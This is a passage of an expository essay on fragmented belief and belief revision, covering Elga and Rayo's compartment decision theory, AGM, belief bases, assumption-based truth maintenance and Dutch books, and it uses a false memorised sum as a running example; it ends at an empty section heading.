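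The logics of consistent subsets treat all three pairs of Lewis's beliefs alike, but he used only two of the pairs. Norby describes a man called Magellan who divides similar beliefs differently. Magellan sometimes gives directions based on his beliefs that Apple Street runs north–south and Banana Street runs east–west, and at other times based on his belief that the two streets are parallel.

A list of beliefs therefore doesn't determine what a divided agent will do. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with two witnesses to a crime. One confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man with no beard. The other picks out beardless men but helps draw a bearded one. Both could be described as believing that the criminal had a beard and that he did not, yet they would give the police opposite answers in each task.

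People can perform a skill well despite this sort of division. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but Elga and Rayo note that most of them would tell a learner to do the opposite. Their riding doesn't suffer from this, although they may teach it badly.

### Reasons to be divided

Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in *Inquiry* (1984). He held that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each guiding her behaviour in a different kind of situation. In a passage that *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* quotes, he adds that all her actions may be rational even if no single picture of the world guides them all.

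Stalnaker's account of belief gave him a particular need for divided belief states. He identified the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true (Bjerring and Tang, 2023, *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*). If Q is true in every world where P is true, then anyone who believes P also believes Q, which would make everyone logically omniscient.

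An agent whose beliefs are divided into compartments can hold two beliefs without drawing the conclusion that follows from them together. Suppose a football fan believes in one compartment that it is raining, and in another that AC Milan's match will be off if it rains. Each compartment contains everything that follows from the beliefs in it, but neither contains the conclusion that the match is off, so the fan may well set out for the stadium.

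Division explains a failure here, but Egan has argued since 2008 that it can also be useful. Some ways of forming beliefs, including perception, produce belief immediately and are sometimes wrong. In a unified mind, a mistaken belief formed this way would be available for every inference and action. A divided mind can isolate it, so that it misdirects only some of the agent's behaviour while a better-supported belief guides the rest. Egan also imagines a philosophy student who becomes convinced that causation does not exist. She could hardly function if she always kept this in mind, but she can argue for it in the seminar and then rely on her ordinary beliefs about causation when she plays billiards.

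The quarantine argument compares a divided mind with a unified mind that makes the same mistakes. A mind that could check its perceptions before believing them, or give them less credence, might do better than both. Quarantine can also keep corrections out. Egan notes that when someone learns her evidence for a claim was bad, she may drop the claim but keep some of the conclusions she drew from it.

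Limits on memory are another reason for an agent to divide its beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that minds organized like ours must find relevant memories quickly, so they cannot search everything they have stored. In Egan's example, a driver finding her way around Baltimore has no use for her beliefs about New Brunswick. Her beliefs about the two places don't conflict, so the example supports selective recall rather than contradiction. But contradiction is a likely side effect, because an agent that rarely consults two sets of beliefs together has few chances to notice that they conflict.

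### A decision theory for divided agents

Stalnaker's proposal leaves open how an agent with divided beliefs should make decisions. Elga and Rayo address this question in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, beginning with an example about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. The villain Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's reach.

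It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as coherent, and a coherent agent gives every logical truth a credence of 1. The theory therefore implies that he is already certain of the answer and should not make even the tiny effort of reading the note.

Simply dropping the requirement of coherence would permit too much. Someone who understands "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A natural compromise is to require only that credences respect obvious implications: if A obviously implies B, the agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. But a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. Suppose each of the sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously implies the next, and q is the agent's credence function. Then

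q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so q also respects the implication from the first sentence to the last, however hard that is to see. An agent with a single credence function cannot get all the easy steps right without getting the hard results right too.

This is why Elga and Rayo give the agent a separate credence function for each condition of choice. They illustrate the idea with a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in MT. The answer is "dreamt", and someone who is stuck may know the word perfectly well:

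| Condition | Credence function | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | P₁ | high |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | P₂ | low |
| Asked whether "dreamt" is a word ending in MT | P₃ | high |

For Elga and Rayo, what someone believes depends on how they would act across the whole table. In most conditions she treats "dreamt" as a word, so the low credence in the middle row doesn't mean she believes it isn't one. As with Jack and his neighbour, the rows differ only because of a failure of recall. Lewis's case is different because he acts confidently on each of two incompatible maps.

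The rule for choosing is the usual one, applied to a single row. In condition i, the agent should take the option a with the highest expected utility according to Pᵢ:

EUᵢ(a) = Σ Pᵢ(w) × U(a, w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and U(a, w) is the value of doing a if the world is that way. An agent whose table has only one row is the ordinary coherent agent of standard theory.

Each credence function is fully coherent, but the possibilities it covers include some in which words like "and" don't work normally. This is how Watson can be unsure of a logical truth: he lacks information about what makes the sentence true. To stop him from being unsure of everything, Elga and Rayo add an assumption of local coherence. In each condition, the agent must handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly for the sentences it has in mind. If A and B are both in mind, then:

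- P(not-A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B)

The assumption does not require this for sentences the agent is not attending to. A competent agent gets each obvious step right in some condition, but there may be no condition in which it brings all the steps together.

Elga and Rayo apply this to Gottlob Frege, who invented a logical system for mathematics and plainly understood it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him the system was inconsistent. On their account, Frege could make every obvious inference in the system when he attended to the relevant sentences, but he had not attended to the one instance of his axioms that produced the contradiction. He is a useful example because the contradiction was in the subject he knew best.

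Local coherence is still demanding. Suppose a poker player is considering whether the next card will be an ace (4 chances in 52) or a heart (13 in 52), and knows that one card is both. Local coherence requires her credence that it will be an ace or a heart to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 immediately, though many sensible players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci and accept that a realistic standard for people would be messier.

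### Watson's bet

Moriarty next offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

This is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. Suppose his credence in it is 0.2. The expected gain from betting at once is 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15, which is better than declining. Elga and Rayo treat thinking first as an option like any other. If Watson is sure that thinking will settle the matter, he expects to bet only if the sentence is true, for an expected gain of 0.2 × £95 = £19. He should therefore think first, unless the time it takes is worth more than £4 to him.

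Watson works through the sentence a piece at a time, updating every row of his table on what he learns about how each piece works. "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when S is true. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is true, so the second half of the sentence requires W to be true and S to be false. The whole sentence therefore requires S to be both true and false. By the end, his credence in the sentence is 0 and the expected gain from betting is −£5, so he declines the bet.

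In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, Egan (2021) objects that updating every row is much more than Watson needs, since updating the row he is using would be enough to explain his decision. Egan also describes a mistake that the choice rule cannot detect. A parent who has promised to collect the children from school, but doesn't have the promise in mind, may maximize expected utility by staying at work. The choice is correct given the information in the row the parent is using, but the parent should have been using other information.

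Two agents could have the same compartments and reason equally well inside each one, yet differ greatly in competence because one of them often uses the wrong compartment.

### Explanation or redescription

Norby doubts that compartments explain behaviour at all. Under one proposed law, someone who believes P will act as if P is true whenever the compartment containing that belief is active. Norby can find no meaning for "active" except that the compartment's beliefs are guiding behaviour, which reduces the law to the claim that people act as if P is true when they act as if P is true.

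Psychology could give the law some content by identifying when people retrieve particular beliefs. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when she sees the letters "Sal". But Norby argues that a theorist who knows which cues, habits and recent events bring a belief to mind no longer needs compartments.

Elga and Rayo reply that a table can explain behaviour by showing that many separate acts fit a pattern. Its conditions should be narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, and broad enough to keep the description systematic. This standard is vague, but it rules out some tables. The map that Lewis uses on Nassau Street predicts where he will point for north, where he will point for Ottawa, and where he will look for the sunset. A theorist who had seen him do one of these things could predict the others, and those predictions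 could turn out to be wrong.

Norby's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that too many states will count as belief if believing P takes no more than acting as if P is true in some conditions. Suppose someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. He acts as if the tooth is gold without believing it. By this standard, an observer would find contradictory beliefs in anyone who was merely playing along. A further condition, perhaps about what caused the state, might exclude such cases, but Norby thinks it would miss how belief works differently from these other states.

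### Too much logic inside each compartment

Bjerring and Tang grant that minds have compartments but object to the theory's treatment of each compartment as a set of possible worlds. On that treatment, a compartment contains everything that follows from its contents. Suppose a first-year logic student knows two premises and a few general rules, such as modus ponens, all within one compartment. The premises are true and the rules work in every world in that compartment, so the first conclusion is true in every world too, and so is each later step of any proof that builds on it. The student would therefore know results far too complicated for her to work out.

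One response is to divide her mind so finely that the premises and the rules never share a compartment. But then she might believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still be unable to conclude that Rome has many fountains. She would lose the basic competence that Elga and Rayo set out to preserve.

Elga and Rayo could say instead that an agent has logical information only about the sentences it has in mind, and never knows a rule in full generality. Bjerring and Tang answer that students plainly do learn general rules. They also find it hard to see how a sentence could be out of mind when all its parts are in mind. If a student is attending to A, B and "A and B", it would be strange if she could not also have "B and (A and B)" in mind.

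This objection is a serious problem for the formal model, but less serious for the broader idea that conflicting beliefs can guide different tasks, because Lewis's behaviour on the street and on the train doesn't depend on any limit to his logical ability. It also makes Norby's worry harder to answer. A theorist needs narrow compartments to avoid crediting agents with more logical ability than they have, and broad ones to avoid merely listing their behaviour. It isn't obvious that any single division can do both.

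Division may be the wrong explanation for many failures of reasoning. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows how every piece can move, and he would learn no new facts from an explanation of his mistake. Schwarz observes that people in this position can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts, but not seven or eight. A barrier between compartments doesn't explain that pattern. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also contrasts division with a rival approach, on which thinkers have limited access to what they believe because of how they process their representations.

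The two explanations may suit different cases. Lewis had only three beliefs to combine, which would have taken no special skill. His failure to notice that they conflicted looks much more like a failure to bring them together than an inability to handle that many beliefs.

### What fixes the boundaries

Egan lists questions, tasks, physical locations and incoming stimuli as things that might separate compartments. Elga and Rayo leave mental mechanisms out of their account because they want to be able to say that two creatures have the same information available for the same purpose even if their minds work in completely different ways. A drawback is that two theorists with different aims may draw up different tables of which information an agent has available for which purposes, and nothing in the agent would show that either table is wrong.

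The philosophers Bendaña and Mandelbaum give a psychological answer in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. As Egan presents their view, compartments should correspond to how a mind stores its representations. A mind may also store the same information more than once, which would explain why new evidence can change someone's behaviour in one setting but not in another.

Evidence about memory could refute a claim of this kind, so it is not trivial in the way Norby fears. But the known divisions in memory don't obviously match the compartments the claim requires. Norby notes that people appear to have separate systems for knowledge about animals and knowledge about tools, yet a person can recall some beliefs within one system without recalling others. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture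 of an octopus could remind her of the first two beliefs but not the third, even though all three concern animals.

A psychological account must also explain Ron, the expert chess player who gives terrible advice during his own game. Egan suspects that Bendaña and Mandelbaum's proposal has trouble with such cases, because it may not distinguish finely enough between different kinds of behaviour in the same circumstances.

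Despite these problems, the psychological approach has an advantage when an agent faces new conditions. A table based on past behaviour covers only conditions in which the agent has already been observed. A theorist who knew how the agent stored and retrieved its beliefs might be able to predict which ones it would use in a new condition.

### Tasks that cross a boundary

Lewis could walk from Nassau Street to the railway without difficulty because both of his maps showed them as parallel. An agent can safely combine two compartments when the task depends only on what they have in common. Sketching the whole town with an arrow for north also depends on things the two maps don't have in common.

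Elga and Rayo's theory doesn't predict what Lewis would do if he tried to draw a map of the town. Their model specifies some of the logical information that becomes available in a new condition, but not which beliefs about the town will come to mind. He might rely throughout on the mental map he uses on the street and produce a tidy drawing that he would reject on the train, or do the reverse. Or he might recall all three beliefs, notice the conflict and go to look at a real map. Egan points out that philosophers have also done little work on how an agent should merge its compartments once it finds a conflict, beyond easy verdicts such as that it should not infer everything from the conflict.

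An agent can therefore stay competent while holding inconsistent beliefs in separate compartments, and if it repeats a few familiar tasks, the inconsistencies may never cause it problems. A generalist has to combine beliefs from far more compartments. Ten compartments form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an agent with many compartments is unlikely to have practised combining every pair. Most pairs may agree on everything that matters. How many conflict, and how often a new task brings a conflicting pair together, depends on the agent and its work.

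## How beliefs are revised when they conflict

The traveller with two conflicting reports about her gate has to stop believing one of them. The theory of belief revision concerns which beliefs an agent should give up in such a case, and how many others it should change along with them. It also helps explain why only some false beliefs damage related beliefs.

### The AGM theory

Most work on belief revision builds on a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislature that repeals a rule faces a problem similar to that of a person giving up a belief, because the remaining rules may still imply the one it repealed.

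The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K that is closed under logical consequence. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is everything that X implies. No real agent believes everything its beliefs imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it believes it.

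A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that the remainder does not imply p.
- Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Levi defined revision as contraction followed by expansion, or K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". A traveller who learns that her flight does not leave from gate 4 first gives up her belief that it does, then adds the new information.

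Contraction is the hard step because there is usually more than one way to do it. Suppose the traveller believed that all flights to Lisbon leave from gate 4 and that hers is a flight to Lisbon. She must now give up one of these beliefs as well, and logic does not determine which. In AGM theory, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

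A revision carried out this way always satisfies six postulates, and any operation that satisfies all six can be carried out this way:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains everything it implies |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what follows from p and its old beliefs |
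| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a self-contradictory input can make the result inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |

Contraction has a similar list of postulates, including Recovery, the most disputed in the theory. Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, means that an agent who gives up p and later accepts it again gets back all its old beliefs. Suppose a woman reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. She then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By Recovery, she should again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her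 only evidence was the novel.

### The order in which beliefs go

Gärdenfors proposed that when beliefs conflict, an agent should first give up the least entrenched ones, meaning those least useful in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains a great deal, so an agent should usually keep it and give up a single observation that conflicts with it.

If p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because an agent cannot give up q and keep p. A conjunction is only as entrenched as its least entrenched part. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Roughly, the agent keeps q if it would still accept "p or q" once p was in doubt.

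In the standard theory, only logical truths have the highest level of entrenchment, so an agent can give up any other belief if the evidence requires it. The theory as it stands therefore cannot describe an agent who would keep believing a false sum whatever the evidence.

### Only one inconsistent belief set

In the AGM theory of belief revision, a belief set contains everything that follows logically from it. A contradiction entails every sentence, so any belief set that contains both P and not-P contains every sentence in the language. There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set. Lewis had inconsistent beliefs about the layout of Princeton, and Frege's axioms for mathematics were inconsistent. The theory gives both men the same belief set, which implies that Lewis is as confused about mathematics as Frege and that both believe the Moon is made of cheese.

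The AGM theory offers an agent with inconsistent beliefs no good way to restore consistency. The agent could try contracting its belief set, but the set no longer records which sentences it started with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "all distinctions have been lost". The theory can keep a consistent agent consistent, but it cannot describe an agent who is inconsistent on one subject and sensible on the rest.

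Levi's interpretation makes this less absurd, since someone with contradictory beliefs may in some sense be committed to everything. But it does not help predict what the person will do or which of their beliefs remain useful.

### Belief bases and the source of a conflict

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others start instead from a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs an agent holds explicitly. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no independent reason to believe it. This second claim is not on the list, and the person drops it if they stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.

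Two agents can have the same belief set but different bases. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. They then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still thinks Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't.

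Bases also let us distinguish one inconsistency from another. Lewis's base contains three conflicting sentences about Princeton, and Frege's contains his axioms. The two lists differ even though each implies every sentence, so each man can repair his own conflict without changing his other beliefs.

To do this, the agent looks for kernels. A kernel for a sentence is a smallest set of beliefs that implies it, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. The kernels for a contradiction are the smallest sets of beliefs that conflict. Lewis's three beliefs form one such kernel, because any two of them are consistent. To restore consistency, the agent removes at least one belief from every kernel. In Hansson's semi-revision, the agent adds the new information to its base first and then makes these cuts:

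new base = (B ∪ {p}) − σ(kernels of B ∪ {p})

Here B is the old belief base, and σ selects at least one member of each conflicting kernel for removal. σ may select p, in which case the agent rejects the new information. Unlike in AGM revision, the agent passes through an inconsistent state before reaching a consistent one.

*Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann, 2000) uses this method to find faults in circuits. In one example, component Y switches its output on when its input is off. Y's output goes to component Z, which switches its own output on if it receives any signal. A technician sees that Y's input and Z's output are both off. If both components worked, Z's output would be on. The kernel contains what the technician saw, the descriptions of Y and Z, and the assumptions that both work. The method removes one of those assumptions if it can, so it concludes that Y or Z is broken.

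Trusting the circuit diagram and looking for a faulty component is sensible if components break more often than diagrams are wrong. But if the diagram is wrong, someone using this method will diagnose a working component as faulty.

### Repairing only the relevant part

The six AGM postulates allow an agent to overreact to any conflict by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the new information and its consequences. For example, a traveller who revised her beliefs this way after learning that her gate had changed would also lose unrelated beliefs, such as what her own name is.

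Makinson and Kourousias (2006), in *Respecting relevance in belief change*, give a subtler example. In concrete terms, suppose the traveller believes that her flight leaves from gate 4 and that it is raining. Her belief set then also contains "the flight leaves from gate 4 if and only if it is raining", which follows from these two beliefs. When she gives up the belief about the gate, AGM theory allows her to keep this odd connection and drop the belief about the rain. If she then accepts that the flight does not leave from gate 4, she will conclude that it isn't raining.

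Rohit Parikh proposed a remedy in 1999. The agent divides its vocabulary into groups so that it can restate its beliefs as separate lists, each using words from only one group. There is always exactly one finest division. A belief is irrelevant to a sentence if no group in that division contains words from both. Makinson and Kourousias report that if the agent restates its beliefs in this form before giving up a sentence, it never loses a belief irrelevant to that sentence. The traveller's restated beliefs are "gate 4" and "rain", so she can give up one and keep the other.

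Makinson and Kourousias do not think agents should always follow Parikh's rule. The traveller might be more certain that the gate and the rain are connected than she is about the weather, perhaps because the airline uses gate 4 only when it rains. She would then be right to change her mind about the rain.

Parikh's method would also do little to keep a false sum from affecting other beliefs. Number words occur in beliefs about beads, money, distances and dates, so beliefs about arithmetic are hard to separate from the rest. The method cannot locate an existing conflict either, because all inconsistent sets of beliefs are logically equivalent and an agent could restate one as any other.

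Wassermann and Hansson (1999), in *Local Change*, work with belief bases and so avoid this last problem. Given a claim, they collect every belief used in some minimal consistent argument for or against it. They call this collection a compartment, and the agent makes its changes there. Someone can then correct her beliefs about a flight while her beliefs about Princeton remain inconsistent. Unlike Lewis's two maps, such a compartment depends on the claim in question and contains all the agent's beliefs that bear on it.

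The result of a revision can depend on how the agent has written down its beliefs. In a 1998 workshop discussion of Hansson and Wassermann's preliminary report on *Local Change*, Tom Costello found it strange that the logic treated a conjunction differently from its two parts. Wassermann answered that this depended on how the agent retrieved relevant beliefs. The clerk who typed two facts about a flight as a single entry faced the same issue.

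Local methods also reduce the work of revision. Wassermann points out in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (1998) that the AGM theory assumes a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. A belief set can be infinite, and *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists limited computing power among the reasons to use bases instead. Even a finite base can be hard to repair. Twenty separate pairs of conflicting beliefs allow 2²⁰ minimal repairs, or just over a million, so the agent needs a ranking such as entrenchment to avoid comparing them all.

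Wassermann shows how much work an agent can save by searching for relevant beliefs instead of examining all of them. In a circuit with eleven components, a program starts from the points that a technician observed and follows the connections outward. It retrieves three components, two of which matter to the fault. The program looks at the nearest components first and can stop when it runs out of time. An agent that stops early may miss a relevant belief and leave a conflict in place.

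### Keeping several lines of reasoning apart

Sometimes an agent needs to explore both sides of a conflict before it gives up a belief. In the 1980s, many AI programs used a truth maintenance system, a component that recorded how each conclusion depended on others. The usual design, based on Jon Doyle's 1979 work, marked every statement as believed or not believed and kept the believed ones consistent. The program could therefore pursue only one line of reasoning at a time.

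De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this restriction by labelling each statement with the sets of assumptions that support it. For example, suppose that one clerk, Ana, reports that a flight leaves from gate 4, and another, Ben, reports that it leaves from gate 9. The program also has a rule that if both clerks are reliable, neither needs retraining. It then learns that a flight can leave from only one gate:

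| Statement | Assumptions behind it at first | Assumptions behind it after the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves from gate 4 | Ana is reliable | Ana is reliable |
| The flight leaves from gate 9 | Ben is reliable | Ben is reliable |
| Neither clerk needs retraining | Both are reliable | None that are consistent |

The program records "Ana is reliable" and "Ben is reliable" as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. Only the conclusion that relied on both loses its support. The program can still work out what to do if Ana is right and what to do if Ben is right, and compare the two.

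Like Harman, de Kleer thought that a contradiction need not invalidate the conclusions that don't depend on it. In his view, earlier designers insisted on consistency because it took a lot of computation to find out which conclusions a contradiction affected. The labels make this easy to check.

Records of past conflicts also save work. De Kleer gives a small puzzle with three two-way choices, each requiring a slow calculation. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations. A program that backtracks at each dead end needs 14, and it could skip eight of those by remembering its results, avoiding known conflicts and ordering its checks better.

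### Counting 444 beads

The false sum 222 + 222 = 555 shows what these theories imply for an error that an agent may or may not be able to correct. Suppose the agent has memorized the sum and never works it out by ordinary addition, which would expose the mistake without any beads. It tips two trays of beads into a bowl, and it believes the following:

- Trays: each tray held 222 beads.
- Counting: its counting is reliable.
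- No loss: no beads were lost on the way to the bowl.
- Sum: 222 + 222 = 555.

The agent then counts the beads in the bowl and gets 444. Trays, No loss and Sum together imply that there are 555, but Counting implies that there are 444. The four beliefs and the result of the count form a kernel, so the agent can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

If the agent can give up Sum, it probably should, because Sum is a single memorized fact, whereas thousands of other beliefs depend on the agent's ability to count. After dropping Sum, the agent works out from the beads that 222 + 222 = 444 and doesn't need to revise its other beliefs.

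Suppose instead that Sum is a protected belief. The agent must now find another explanation:

| Belief given up | What the agent may conclude | What the error now affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trays | A tray did not hold 222 beads | Its memory or records of the trays |
| Counting | It miscounted the bowl | Its view of its own abilities |
| No loss | 111 beads disappeared | Its view of physical objects |

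A single unexpected count is easy to explain away, since some beads might have rolled under the table. But the agent can recount the trays, seal the bowl and try again with coins, and an accident becomes less plausible each time the result recurs. The agent may eventually adopt a general rule that 111 objects vanish whenever two groups of 222 come together.

This rule is absurd, but it predicts counts correctly. The agent expects 555 objects, subtracts 111 and predicts 444. The two errors cancel out, so someone who tested only its count predictions would find nothing wrong.

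The errors stop cancelling when the agent uses scales. If each bead weighs 2 grams, the beads in each tray weigh 444 grams and those in the bowl weigh 888. The agent's other sums are correct, so it knows that 444 + 444 = 888 and that no weight is missing. It must then believe that 111 beads vanished without changing the total weight, although every bead it has weighed was 2 grams. To keep Sum, it has to give up another belief, perhaps its trust in the scales.

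Giving up Counting can undermine even more of the agent's beliefs. The agent probably learned by counting that each tray held 222 beads, so that belief loses its support, as does everything else it knows by counting. If the agent instead rejects only its count of this bowl, it loses fewer beliefs, but the same conflict can arise when it counts the next bowl.

### Theories that allow protected beliefs

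Several later theories drop the assumption that an agent can give up any belief except a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that assumption unrealistic, because actual agents have some beliefs besides logical truths that nothing would make them abandon. In shielded contraction, an agent can give up only beliefs listed as retractable, and trying to remove any other belief changes nothing.

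Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, applies the same idea to new information. The agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. If the new information is consistent with this core, the agent revises its other beliefs as usual. If not, it rejects the information.

Direct and indirect evidence therefore affect the agent with the beads very differently. Suppose its only core beliefs relevant to the beads are Sum and the belief that 444 and 555 are different numbers. If a teacher tells it that 222 + 222 = 444, the agent rejects this and keeps its other beliefs. A count of 444 beads is only indirect evidence against Sum and is consistent with the core, so the agent accepts it and then has to give up Trays, Counting or No loss to keep Sum.

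If all four beliefs belonged to the core, the agent would reject the count. This would keep its beliefs consistent, but the agent would have to ignore what it had just seen. In selective revision, an agent can accept part of the new information, so it might accept that it had counted what was in the bowl but not that the result was 444.

An agent need not protect a belief permanently. In *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*, Booth starts with a model like Makinson's and adds a second operation that revises the core. An agent that can do this might keep Sum after one strange count and give it up after fifty. Until then, it would still need to explain each strange count, and it might keep some of those explanations even after giving up Sum.

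### Leaving the sum out of the task

A fourth way for the agent to keep Sum is to stop using it for beads. It still answers 555 when someone asks for 222 + 222, but it predicts how many beads are in the bowl by counting on from 222, one bead at a time. The agent can also keep Trays, Counting and No loss, because all three are consistent with a count of 444.

The agent cannot draw this boundary by relevance alone. The argument that the bowl holds 555 beads uses Sum, so Wassermann and Hansson's method would put Sum in the compartment for that question. Their method keeps unrelated conflicts out of a task, but here the agent must exclude a belief that is clearly relevant.

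De Kleer's system comes closer. A program could treat Sum as an assumption and include it in the label on the conclusion that there are 555 beads. After the count, it would record that Trays, Counting, No loss and Sum cannot all hold, and then continue with the first three. It could still use Sum in another line of reasoning. Someone would have to specify which line to use for beads, because the labels only record which assumptions are compatible.

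The agent must also decide how far the exclusion extends. If it covers only beads, the agent will face the same conflict with coins, and again with grams and dollars. If it covers everything the agent might count or measure, Sum will hardly count as a belief, because it will affect almost nothing except what the agent says when asked.

Excluding the sum also has a drawback, because the agent then needs another way to do every task from which it excludes the belief. Counting on from 222 is one such way, but it is slower than remembering an answer. Without a substitute, the agent avoids the false prediction but can't make any prediction.

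### When an error spreads

The bead example suggests that a false belief damages an agent's other beliefs if the agent protects it from revision, new evidence bears on it, and no boundary keeps it out of the task.

A belief doesn't have to be immune to revision to survive a conflict. The agent gives up the least entrenched belief in the kernel, so it keeps Sum as long as it holds one of the others less firmly. A firmly held belief can therefore do the same damage as one that can't be revised, at least until the evidence against it builds up. The revision also tends to introduce an error into whatever the agent was least sure of, which may have little to do with arithmetic.

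Evidence matters because a false belief that never conflicts with anything gives the agent no reason to change its other beliefs. An agent that never had to combine two groups of 222 could keep believing Sum for life, but a false belief about small numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, would conflict with what it observes every day.

A boundary protects the agent's other beliefs only if it separates Sum from the evidence. If the agent stored its beliefs about beads and coins separately but used Sum for both, it would have to explain missing beads in one compartment and missing coins in the other.

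All of this assumes that the agent tries to restore consistency. An agent that followed Harman's advice about conflicts it cannot easily repair might instead keep both Sum and its trust in counting, and avoid drawing conclusions from the two together. Its beliefs would be inconsistent, but it would have a more accurate view of physical objects than an agent that believed in vanishing beads. If an agent cannot give up a false belief, restoring consistency can make its other beliefs less accurate.

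## What incoherence costs an agent, and what coherence costs

An agent that leaves a conflict in its beliefs avoids the work of repairing it, but the conflict may harm the agent in other ways. Philosophers have argued that every agent with incoherent credences is open to bets that are certain to lose it money, and that its credences are less accurate than they need to be. But checking for coherence can take more computation than any agent could ever do.

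### A sure loss of 20 cents

Suppose a café owner has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain on Saturday and a credence of 0.5 that it won't. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. A ticket on a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. She will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket on rain and up to 50 cents for a ticket on no rain, so a bookmaker sells her one of each:

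| | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays | $0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| She receives if it rains | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| She receives if it stays dry | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. To construct one, the bookmaker needs to know her credences but nothing about the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, any credences that violate the probability axioms allow a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent credences allow none, at least when the number of bets is finite.

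This is less of a threat than it sounds. The café owner can refuse to bet, and Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, grants that there are no bookmakers who know people's credences and can force them to bet. The owner might even profit. If she is as willing to sell tickets at these prices as to buy them, a customer could pay her $1.20 for the pair and get back only $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek emphasized this symmetry between sure losses and sure gains, but he also offered a way to break it. A sensible agent accepts bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones, so coherent agents can also end up with sure gains, while only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

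Christensen treats the Dutch book as a symptom of a defect in the credences themselves. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes the defect as a divided mind, in which the agent gives the same thing two different values. The café owner's two tickets are together worth exactly a dollar, but she values them at $1.20 when she considers them separately. Armendt adds that the flaw may be minor and that other interests can outweigh it.

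The argument assumes that someone who would pay 70 cents for one ticket and 50 cents for another should be willing to pay $1.20 for both. This assumption, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

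### Losses across compartments

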